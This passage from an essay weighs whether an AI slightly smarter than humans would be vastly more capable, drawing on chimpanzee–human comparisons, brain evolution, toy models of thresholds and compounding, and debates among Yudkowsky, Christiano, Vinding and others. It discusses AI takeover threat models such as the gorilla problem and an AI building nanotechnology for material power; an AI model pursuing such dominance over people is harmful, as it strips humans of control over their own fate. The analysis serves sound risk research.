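# Intelligence and capability across species: what the gaps between snakes, dogs, chimpanzees and humans say about a slightly smarter AI

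## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate what a machine more intelligent than people could do by looking at what people can do that other animals cannot. They usually compare several species in order of increasing intelligence. Snakes find and kill prey and avoid predators. Dogs can do much more. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) collects experiments in which dogs respond to human gestures, understand parts of human language and solve spatial puzzles. Chimpanzees use tools to get food and to groom, recognise abstract symbols and solve unfamiliar problems. Humans build nuclear reactors and decide how much of the chimpanzees' forest remains.

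The ranking of snakes, dogs, chimpanzees and humans from least to most intelligent rests largely on impression, even though it looks obvious. Wiles (2024), in a draft essay on controlling AI, ranks snakes lowest and dogs between snakes and people, and suggests that dogs work well with people because they are close to us in intellect. But people bred dogs to work with them, so ease of cooperation is a poor measure of intelligence. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* ranks humans first, "at least by our own definition of intelligence".

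Chimpanzees and bonobos share about 99 percent of their DNA with humans, according to Scientific American's *Tiny Genetic Differences between Humans and Other Primates Pervade the Genome*, and the human brain is anatomically very similar to those of other primates. If these seemingly small biological differences explain the large gap in capability, a machine slightly more intelligent than humans might be far more capable than they are, in ways they could not foresee. Critics reply that language and accumulated culture explain the gap, that intelligence has no single scale, or that other factors soon limit what extra intelligence can achieve.

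### Intelligence, capability and dominance

The word "intelligence" has several meanings, and the argument depends on which one is used. Here it means how well a single mind learns, reasons and solves unfamiliar problems, leaving aside what others have taught it and what it owns. In this sense, a chimpanzee shows intelligence when it works out a new way to reach food, but a physicist does not become more intelligent by buying a faster computer.

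Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word in a similar way, for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and expressly leaves out "achieving objectives". By contrast, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. This makes it almost true by definition that a more intelligent agent gets more done, which leaves little to discover about whether intelligence leads to results.

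Capability is what an agent or a group can bring about, given its intelligence, knowledge, tools, numbers and opportunities. A more intelligent animal can be individually less capable. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. His examples of human control over the environment all required groups of people: the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider (a particle accelerator near Geneva) and the Bingham Canyon Mine (an open-pit copper mine in Utah). Comparing "a chimpanzee" with "a human" therefore often means comparing one animal's skills with the work of billions of people, many of them from earlier generations.

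Dominance means that one species decides the conditions under which another lives. Humans dominate chimpanzees, whose survival depends on human choices about land and hunting. Greater intelligence does not always bring dominance. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that lions and leopards kill chimpanzees fairly often.

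### The inference in five premises

The inference from animals to machines circulates in several versions. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists one as the "second species argument". Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes another, which he goes on to reject: AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, and its actions will be as inscrutable to us as science and politics are to them. Written out, the reasoning runs:

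1. An observer can rank species by intelligence.
2. The step from chimpanzee to human was small.
3. The difference in capability between the two species is vast.
4. A similarly small step above humans could have a similar effect.
5. The less intelligent party cannot foresee what the more intelligent one will do.

The argument also requires that the difference in intelligence caused the difference in capability, an assumption that is easy to leave unstated. AI Impacts does state it, attributing human dominance mainly to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". Coordination is partly a property of groups, so even this version does not attribute human dominance entirely to individual minds. Premise 4 is only that a small step "could" have a large effect. That is hard to rule out, but a forecast needs some reason to expect it.

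Those who expect large returns from small gains accept all five premises, sometimes with a looser version of premise 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares loosen that premise in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always mean more power. But they see a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees, and think another could open between machines and humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject premise 1 outright because they think any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary.

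Vinding grants premise 3 but disputes premise 4. He calls the difference in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". He attributes it to symbolic language and cumulative culture, in which each generation passes on and improves knowledge and techniques until no individual could have invented the whole. On this account, humans crossed a threshold, a level of ability at which something previously impossible becomes possible, and crossing the same threshold again would bring nothing new. A defender can answer that a different threshold may lie above humans. One commenter on the chimpanzee post takes this possibility seriously but adds that nobody knows where the next threshold is.

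Premise 4 also fails if each increase in intelligence brings less benefit than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that machines improving themselves over many rounds would face diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. His argument applies less to a small step, since he allows that falling research productivity may not badly hinder work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

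Premise 2 has critics on both sides. If the step in intelligence was large, the chimpanzee case is no precedent for a small step above humans. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* instead questions whether humans are much smarter than animals. It observes that humans who grew up among animals do not obviously solve problems better than animals do, and that language confounds any comparison. If this is right, the step was small, but intelligence did not produce the reactors. However, feral children are weak evidence, because severe neglect harms development.

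Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 for the two species today, but it is less secure for most of their history. A commenter on the chimpanzee post quotes David Chapman's claim in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Another commenter stresses that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding techniques learned from one another, so some of the gap must be old.

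The main objection to premise 5 is that people are not in the chimpanzees' position. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people, as Carlsmith says, will be able to control many aspects of the processes that produce new intelligent agents. They can also test what they build. Control and testing may not be enough to foresee what these agents will do, and Carlsmith leaves open whether the control will be adequate.

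### How capability can vary with intelligence

Premise 4 is a claim about a rate: how much capability a given amount of extra intelligence brings. Economists measure such rates with elasticity, and the same measure works here:

elasticity = percentage change in capability ÷ percentage change in intelligence

An elasticity of 1 means proportional returns, so 10 percent more intelligence gives 10 percent more capability. At an elasticity of 3, the same gain gives 30 percent more capability, and at 0.5 it gives 5 percent.

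If capability is proportional to intelligence, a graph of capability against intelligence is a straight line from the origin. If the elasticity is constant and above 1, the curve bends upwards, and each extra point of intelligence adds more capability than the last. If it is constant and between 0 and 1, the curve still rises, but each point adds less than the last. A stepped curve is nearly flat except at thresholds, where it rises sharply, so its elasticity is close to zero in most places and very high in a few. Other curves level off near a ceiling, where more intelligence adds almost no capability.

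Chimpanzees and humans give us two points on a graph of capability against intelligence. Very different curves can pass through both points, and the forecast for a machine slightly more intelligent than humans depends on the curve's shape beyond the human point.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It covers only one kind of capability, and in his formal treatment "proportionate" sets a minimum. If G measures intelligence and H measures design capacity, then whenever system *a* has a higher G than system *b*,

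H(*a*) / H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*).

On Chalmers's thesis, a machine with twice the intelligence would have at least twice the design capacity. He notes that the thesis could fail if a 10 percent increase in intelligence yielded only a 5 percent increase in the next generation of machines and 2.5 percent in the one after, an elasticity of 0.5 at each step.

He finds the thesis plausible partly because of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and could not have done what he did, so the example concerns design capacity and not intelligence. He also objects that one observation from the early days of computing gives the slope at only one point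 on the curve and cannot establish it elsewhere. This objection applies equally to the step from chimpanzee to human.

### Why "slightly smarter" needs a yardstick

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a percentage change in it has no agreed meaning. In clear cases, though, we can still say that one mind is more intelligent than another. Carlsmith compares intelligence to the quality of a house, which depends on many things, though a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, gives the example of two siblings. It is hard to call either smarter if one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, but it is silly to insist that they are equally smart if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* borrows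 an example about size from the mock-serious paper *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. Height, volume and weight are all measures of largeness and none is the accepted one, yet nobody doubts that some machines are larger than people.

These replies justify ranking one system above another when it is better at nearly everything, but they don't show how far apart the two are in intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a scoring model that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, and point out that an equally plausible model would give a very different number. Even *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which proposes a definition for comparing humans with AI agents, leaves open whether that definition extends to animals.

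The lack of a unit affects more than precision, because a change of scale can reverse the apparent result. Take three invented systems, A, B and C, which score 10, 20 and 30 on a test and can complete 1, 10 and 100 tasks a day. From A to B the score rises by 100 percent and capability by 900 percent, an elasticity of 9. From B to C the score rises by only 50 percent and capability again by 900 percent, an elasticity of 18. Two other testers could give the same systems different scores in the same order:

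| Scores of A, B and C | Tasks per day | Elasticity, A to B | Elasticity, B to C | Apparent returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 1, 10, 100 | 9 | 18 | Far above proportional, and growing |
| 1, 10, 100 | 1, 10, 100 | 1 | 1 | Proportional |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 1, 10, 100 | about 0.09 | about 0.09 | Far below proportional |

The systems are identical in every row. Adding 100 to each original score would also change the elasticities, because percentage changes are only meaningful on a scale with a true zero; 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. If capability jumps at a certain level of intelligence, it still jumps under any continuous rescaling of intelligence that keeps the scores in the same order, and any ceiling on capability stays the same. A claim about a threshold can therefore be true or false without a unit of intelligence, but a claim that returns are more than proportional needs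 one.

Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuition. But intuitions about spacing differ, and the forecast depends on the spacing. The *Superintelligence FAQ* sketches an imaginary scale on which computers gain two points a year and match rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, average humans in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. On this scale, computers take 70 years to cross the human range. If that range covered only four points, they would cross it in two years at the same rate. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) leans towards the narrower spacing, asking whether the gap between a mouse and an average person is not immeasurably greater than the gap between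 that person and Einstein.

"A modest gain" is undefined for the same reason. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) takes superhuman systems to be "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", and the size of "somewhat" depends on the measure chosen. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about one percent, but that figure measures how closely related they are. Gorillas share 98 percent of their DNA with humans, only one point less than chimpanzees do, and we can learn little about their minds from that difference.

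Researchers mostly fall back on one of three yardsticks. Physical inputs, such as neurons for animals and computation for machines, have real units and a zero, but their relation to intelligence is disputed. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who equates hardware with intelligence must conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Test scores come closer to what people mean by intelligence, but the spacing between them depends on the choice of questions and the scoring method. Contest results give a gap a concrete meaning, but only for that contest. In chess, for example, Elo ratings turn the difference between two players into an expected score. The yardsticks can give very different results for the same progress. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which computing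 power for chess and Go programs grew exponentially while their ratings rose only linearly.

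## The case that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in capability

There is no agreed way to measure how much capability a small gain in intelligence brings, so people who expect it to bring a lot argue mainly from the one large jump we know of, between apes and humans.

### The gorilla problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes human dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains", not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He reasons that every invention, theory and philosophical idea had to come from a human mind, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), likewise calls everything civilisation has to offer "the product of our intelligence".

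Bostrom later expanded the essay's theme into a book with the same title. According to the summary published by the Oxford Martin School (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. Humans have one advantage, according to the summary, because they make the first move.

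Russell calls this the gorilla problem. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. In Campanella's (2024) retelling of the story behind the name, the forebears of today's gorillas gave rise by accident to the human lineage roughly ten million years ago, and so to a physically weaker species that would marginalise their other descendants.

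Russell asks about substantially greater intelligence, which a machine slightly above us may not have. Oxford University Press also assumes a large gap in its description of Bostrom's book, where machines could become as powerful relative to us as we are to other animals if their brains surpass ours "as ours surpass those of other animals". This comparison supports the case for small gains only if the gap between human and ape intelligence is small. Bostrom considers the human advantage in general intelligence modest, and thinks it compounded because each generation built on the achievements of the last.

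Carlsmith calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case in their 2025 book with a parable set two million years ago. Gods are playing a game in which each sponsors a family of species, and the god of the hominids announces that it has nearly won. The others are baffled, because hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and whales have bigger brains. The redwood-god objects that no ape can think its way into orbit, because it would first have to evolve a metabolism that purifies rocket fuel. The gods are judging by what brains have achieved so far, which is not much and gives them no reason to expect rockets.

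The book's online supplement *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* explains why one mental advantage could help with so many different tasks. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to generality, the ability to learn things one was not born understanding. They compare a newcomer who memorises the routes she needs in a town with one who studies the map. The map-reader may be slower on a familiar route, but she can reach new places, avoid traffic and help to plan another town. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

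They also define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, because an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but cannot clear the traffic. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, but we still have to explain the gap between apes and humans however we define intelligence.

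### What the growth of the human brain reveals

Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on how fast a machine could use its intelligence to make itself smarter. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If intellectual output rose in proportion to brain size, four chimpanzees might do the thinking of one human. Yudkowsky thinks no number of chimpanzees could, so he concludes that the fourfold increase in brain size raised intellectual output far more than fourfold.

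Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference was probably in algorithms, the procedures by which a brain processes information, rather than in the extra brain tissue. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did. But the new algorithms did not need a brain a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

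His main argument is about energy. The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Natural selection tends to balance how the body divides its energy. If an extra unit did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that moved energy to the immune system, until the benefits were about equal. If a mutation then let the brain do the same work on 19 percent, the brain could shrink and save the energy, or stay large and do more.

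It should shrink if more thinking has little value. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when they get more efficient bulbs. Similarly, an ancestor that could already outwit deer would gain little from getting better at it.

A bottleneck inside the brain could also prevent growth. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Even if buns required no labour, 54 units would not be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55.

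The growth of hominid brains resembles what economists call the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting than before. Yudkowsky concludes that as hominids evolved, extra thinking kept helping them survive and reproduce, and larger brains kept improving their thinking.

A simple model, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows what rates of diminishing returns the growth of hominid brains rules out. Let *C* be the amount of thinking a brain does and *B* the benefit it brings, and suppose each unit of energy the brain uses offsets a fixed amount of benefit. If *B* grows as the logarithm of *C*, each doubling of thinking adds the same benefit, and a more efficient brain should use exactly as much energy as before. If *B* grows as the square root of *C*, a brain that becomes twice as efficient should use twice the energy. It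 then does four times the thinking for only twice the benefit, an elasticity of 0.5. Brains can therefore grow even when returns are well below proportional. Their growth is evidence against returns that diminish very steeply, but only if better algorithms caused it. More easily obtained food or fiercer competition between hominids could also have enlarged brains.

Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold increase in brain size "tells us very little quantitatively" about the returns on larger brains running the same algorithms. He is also unsure why brains stopped growing at that point. Larger heads make childbirth harder, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution, and allows that the returns may have levelled off. He also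 accepts that a brain 25 percent larger than usual cannot automatically produce superintelligence, because some living people have brains that large.

Yudkowsky suggests that larger brains may have made better algorithms more valuable, and vice versa. In the same way, an innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1 percent is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. He thinks this kind of feedback may have driven hominid evolution. He also thinks adding computing power might set off something similar in an AI, but he sees very little way to estimate how likely that is.

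The argument so far covers only intelligence below the human level. Above that level, Yudkowsky argues from how poorly human minds suit the work they now do. People use brains that evolved to make bows and arrows to program computers, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. So he sees plenty of room for improvement, and knows of no reason why building better minds should suddenly become harder just past the human level. These are good reasons to think more intelligent minds are possible, but not evidence of how much more those minds could do.

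### Three ways a small edge can multiply

A large return on a small gain needs a mechanism. Three are easy to work through with numbers, all of them chosen for illustration.

**Chains of steps.** Many tasks consist of a long series of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* of them in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. The length it completes half the time is

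*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success on each step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

An agent that gets 99.9 percent of steps right can manage tasks ten times as long as one that gets 99 percent right, yet someone who tests single steps will barely notice the difference. Whether the difference is small depends on how we measure reliability. The better agent's success rate is less than 1 percent higher, which makes the elasticity nearly 1,000. But it also makes a tenth as many errors, and if we measure reliability by the average number of steps per error, the elasticity is about 1.

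The calculation assumes that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of steps and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that succeeds on 99.9 percent. People get through long projects largely by checking their work, so a slightly more reliable rival may have a smaller advantage over them than the one in the table. The steps in a real project also differ in difficulty. If the agent gets one step right only half the time, its chance of finishing the project is at most 50 percent, even if it gets every other step right.

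**Repeated contests.** An agent with a 60 percent chance of winning each game is only modestly better than its opponent, by about 70 Elo points in chess terms if we ignore draws. Luck tends to even out over many games, so the agent wins an 11-game match about 75 percent of the time and a 101-game match about 98 percent of the time. With a 55 percent chance per game, it wins the longer match about 84 percent of the time. When two parties compete repeatedly for the same territory or market, a slight advantage can therefore decide who ends up with it.

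The value of a 60 percent chance of winning each game depends on how prizes are awarded. In a 101-game match where the overall winner takes everything, 51 wins are worth as much as 101. If each game has its own prize, the stronger player collects about 60 percent of the prizes. If a single defeat is fatal, the edge is nearly worthless, because the stronger player wins ten games in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time. A small advantage in intelligence may also produce a win rate below 60 percent, especially where chance, greater numbers or a better position decides most games.

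**Thresholds.** A mind may be able to solve a problem that a slightly weaker one cannot. Suppose that a proof requires someone to hold seven ideas in mind, and that nobody can write any of them down or split up the work. Someone who can manage seven may succeed in an afternoon where any number of people who can manage only six would fail. Yudkowsky's remark about chimpanzees has this form. He informally ranks adding minds as the least helpful option, making them larger or faster as more helpful, and improving their design as the most helpful.

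Crossing a single threshold produces a jump on a single problem, but capability covers many problems. If 1,000 problems have thresholds spread evenly along a scale, a mind that moves up by 1% of the scale solves about ten more of them, and total capability rises smoothly. A large jump requires many thresholds close together, or one problem whose solution makes many others solvable. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2013, an AI predicts how proteins fold and goes on to build nanotechnology, which gives it enormous material power. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins in 2020, and no such nanotechnology has followed. AlphaFold is a specialised program and Yudkowsky had a general AI in mind, so his scenario remains untested. But it is hard to tell in advance which problems will make many others solvable.

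Feedback can also create a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses nuclear fission as the model. In a reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves about 370 after 100 generations and almost none after 1,000. A factor of 1.01 gives about 2,700 and then about 21 million, though the underlying physics is nearly the same. AI systems that build better AI systems might cross a similar threshold, but the analogy works only if each round of improvement makes the next one possible, which Thorstad disputes.

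Yudkowsky and Soares think humans crossed at least one threshold. They describe the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware" that chimpanzees have, with no special module for engineering. They do not claim to know what made the difference, but their candidates include communication, abstract thought and a mixture of factors that all had to be good enough at once. They add that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. An AI might need only one more piece to make a jump in capability, or it might need another decade of research.

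Their case for danger requires only that AI systems keep improving at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, even without a jump in capability. In their view, thresholds leave less time to respond, because observers may not see an AI that is slightly better than humans at everything until it is too late to act. Someone could reject the claim that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in capability and still accept their main conclusion about much more intelligent machines.

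### What one lineage can show about machines

The argument from brain growth measures benefits by fitness, meaning success in surviving and leaving descendants, which is different from capability. Yudkowsky himself says that human brains adapted mostly to understanding and outwitting other humans. In that rivalry, a hominid slightly cleverer than its neighbours could have more children even if the group built nothing new. Greater capability also doesn't always bring more children. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky treats as an example of the upper end of human intelligence, had only one child.

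The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the same gap between fitness and capability to question the forecast for machines. The forum post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that selection on chimpanzees did not mainly favour technology, science or the accumulation of culture. We should not be surprised, then, if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at all three, because natural selection had not already made those changes. AI developers, by contrast, select directly for useful work, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more continuously. If he is right, developers will already have made most of the easy improvements by the time a system is slightly more intelligent than humans, and another small step should bring a fairly small benefit.

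*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) ...?* accepts that changes which would have made chimpanzees much better at building up culture probably existed, since humans did evolve. For AI, the question is whether human designers would overlook similar changes in their own machines. They are more likely to overlook them when they train for something other than what they want. For example, a developer who rewards high scores on short tests may see scores rise steadily while an ability that no test covers improves suddenly.

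Science Friday's *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* recounts an older version of this puzzle. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, wondered why people who lived simple lives had brains capable of mathematics and symphonies. He thought survival required a brain only slightly better than an ape's, and attributed the surplus to a world of spirits. Christiano's argument gives a simpler explanation, which is that an ability selection favoured for one purpose can serve many others. The same could happen in a machine, but the size of the surplus would depend on how its developers trained it.

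Only one lineage has built reactors and rockets, so we cannot separate the effect of intelligence from that of everything else that changed, such as hands, diet and group size. We were also bound to observe this case. If such intelligence arose on one planet in a billion, the only people able to ask about it would live on that planet, and they would look back on an unbroken series of gains. Yudkowsky lists this bias among the things a careful estimate must correct for. He also concedes that humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so individual brains may differ less than we would infer from the moon landing.

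## The case that the human jump was a one-time event

Yudkowsky concedes that humans outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. A different explanation of the gap between the two species starts from these advantages. On this reading, a small biological step led to reactors and rockets only because of circumstances that will not recur. Some writers think the step set off cumulative culture, which can begin only once. Christiano thinks the jump was abrupt because natural selection had long neglected abilities that AI developers will pursue from the start.

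### Two leaps between early and modern humans

Vinding agrees that people beat chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks. But, drawing on research on human uniqueness, he points to three more specific traits: the ability to learn language, a strong inclination to learn from one another, and close cooperation within their own groups. He thinks these traits eventually produced two "zero-to-one" differences that no later species could repeat.

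Symbolic language is a gain that can happen only once. It lets people represent complex ideas and pass them on, so any educated person can learn some physics, which no chimpanzee can do. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent successor could improve those predictions only slightly. Some discoveries can also be made only once, such as the main history of life on Earth, which biologists have already worked out.

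The other is cumulative technology. Some animals use tools and a few shape them, but Vinding says only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors. Other animals get their energy by digesting food, whereas humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from its surroundings. People also store knowledge in books and on hard disks. A later species could harvest more energy and store more knowledge, but he regards these as merely quantitative improvements, of the kind people already make every year.

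A quantitative improvement can still be very large. People in 1700 already had symbolic language and cumulative technology, so on these terms the Industrial Revolution was a quantitative change. A machine that opened a gap of that size would meet the expectations of most people who predict large returns from a small gain in intelligence.

Vinding places both leaps between early humans and today's humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science and mathematics as we do, but no culture that could teach them. Language helped people improve their technology, and books and telescopes helped them improve their knowledge. He describes this as recursive self-improvement that happened mostly between brains. A better brain design in a single machine would therefore not bring a comparable jump on its own.

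These dates don't explain how humans became able to learn physics. If early humans could have learned it from a modern teacher and chimpanzees cannot, then biological change between chimpanzees and early humans produced that ability. The change had little effect at first, but its effect became enormous once there was something to learn. A small improvement in a machine could also go unnoticed until circumstances made it valuable.

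In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Henrich argues that genes and culture have driven our evolution together for over a million years, which makes it even harder to separate brains from culture. He calls humans a cultural species and attributes our power to cumulative culture. If groups already had useful techniques a million years ago, people who learned them easily would have left more children, and those children could have preserved more techniques. In that case, culture helped produce the brain that Vinding takes as given. Vinding's starting point of zero is also approximate, because chimpanzees have local traditions.

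Vinding also doubts that there is as much room above humans as people imagine, and he uses chess as a test. An early beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, an expert 2,000 to 2,199, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record at 2,882. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, and needed about a million times more computing power. Yet estimates put the best possible chess machine at only about 3,600, which would place Carlsen much closer to perfection than to a beginner.

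He admits that chess is a limited game. It also has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than perfect play, and science has no known limit of this kind. A gap of 700 rating points is also large for the weaker player, who can expect to score less than 2 percent of the game points under the Elo formula.

### How far past the threshold humans are

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky presents the cultural objection as a series of replies and counter-replies, arguing both sides himself. He begins with the point that if we attribute part of the human advantage to larger populations or to writing, we cannot also attribute that part to better brains. He compares this to a portfolio that returned 20 percent last year, where the more the shares earned, the less the bonds can have earned.

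The natural reply is that these causes depend on one another. If engineers connected chimpanzees' brains so that skills passed directly between them, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Developing technology to the level of nuclear weapons took both writing and human intelligence.

This reply is right about the past, but it doesn't settle how much more capable a slightly smarter AI would be. Suppose capability is the product of intelligence, population and communication. If any of the three is zero, so is capability, but a 10 percent rise in intelligence alone raises capability by only 10 percent. All three can therefore be indispensable, and a slightly smarter machine may still be only proportionally more capable.

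The sceptic in Yudkowsky's exchange then says that speech and writing allowed thinking to accumulate across populations and centuries. If that was a threshold and people have crossed it, better brains cannot produce the same jump again.

But people may have only just crossed the threshold. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who read one another's minds, much as AI systems might copy themselves and transfer thoughts. Compared with them, humans could be 1 percent of the way over the threshold, not 99 percent. A comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* applies the same idea to neural networks. People have to talk, write, read and listen to share what they know, whereas copies of an AI could share their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. In practice this is easiest when the copies are identical, and combining what two copies have learned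 separately is harder.

The sceptic can answer that the first 1 percent may matter more than the other 99. A simple model, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how. Suppose that what a civilisation achieves depends on how much thinking one member can draw on: all of its own, plus a fraction *c* of everyone else's. With *N* members, the total is

1 + *c*(*N* − 1).

| Population | Fraction shared | Thinking one member can draw on |
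|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

In a population of 100 million, going from no sharing to 1 percent sharing multiplies the total by a million, while going from 1 percent to complete sharing multiplies it by only a hundred. A hundredfold gain would still be enormous. The model also reproduces a comparison that Yudkowsky makes on the sceptic's behalf. A thousand individuals who share 1 percent outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything cannot match a hundred million who share 1 percent.

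Yudkowsky objects that noise and inefficiency would blur this conclusion. Such losses can matter a lot when people copy skills. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes exponentially more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the chain breaks on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 percent it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99 percent at the hundredth. In this model the last few percentage points bring the largest gains, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. However, printers and computers already copy text almost perfectly, so most of the remaining losses are in skills that people cannot easily write down.

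Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press, which came before the Industrial Revolution, seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing. Printing cannot be the whole cause of the Industrial Revolution, because Chinese printers were at work centuries before Gutenberg and Britain began to industrialise about three centuries after him. Still, the example suggests that a species already past the threshold of language can make further large gains. Humans made these gains without any known change in their brains, so the example is better evidence for further jumps in capability than for large returns on intelligence.

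He gives less weight to the idea that humans have passed another threshold and can now think anything thinkable, because many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra.

Yudkowsky thinks all gains are one-time gains in a sense. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people went on to invent other things. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent past one, and is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". Humans cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or run very long chains of reasoning without error, and a machine might be able to do all three. He concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

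Several of these advantages do not depend on greater intelligence. A program slightly less intelligent than its programmers can still run on a thousand computers at once. If copying and sharing bring the next jump, the cause will be numbers and communication, as in the cultural account of the human jump. Such a jump could come before any machine is smarter than people.

### What natural selection neglected

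Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, makes a different argument, which would hold even if large thresholds remain. He expects a gradual "takeoff", the passage from AI with modest effects to AI far more powerful than people, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent now.

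Christiano reasons that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version, and that the slightly worse version will have almost as large an effect. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they resemble slightly worse humans but have had almost none of the effect. He explains the exception by arguing that chimpanzees evolved with little selection for technology, science or culture.

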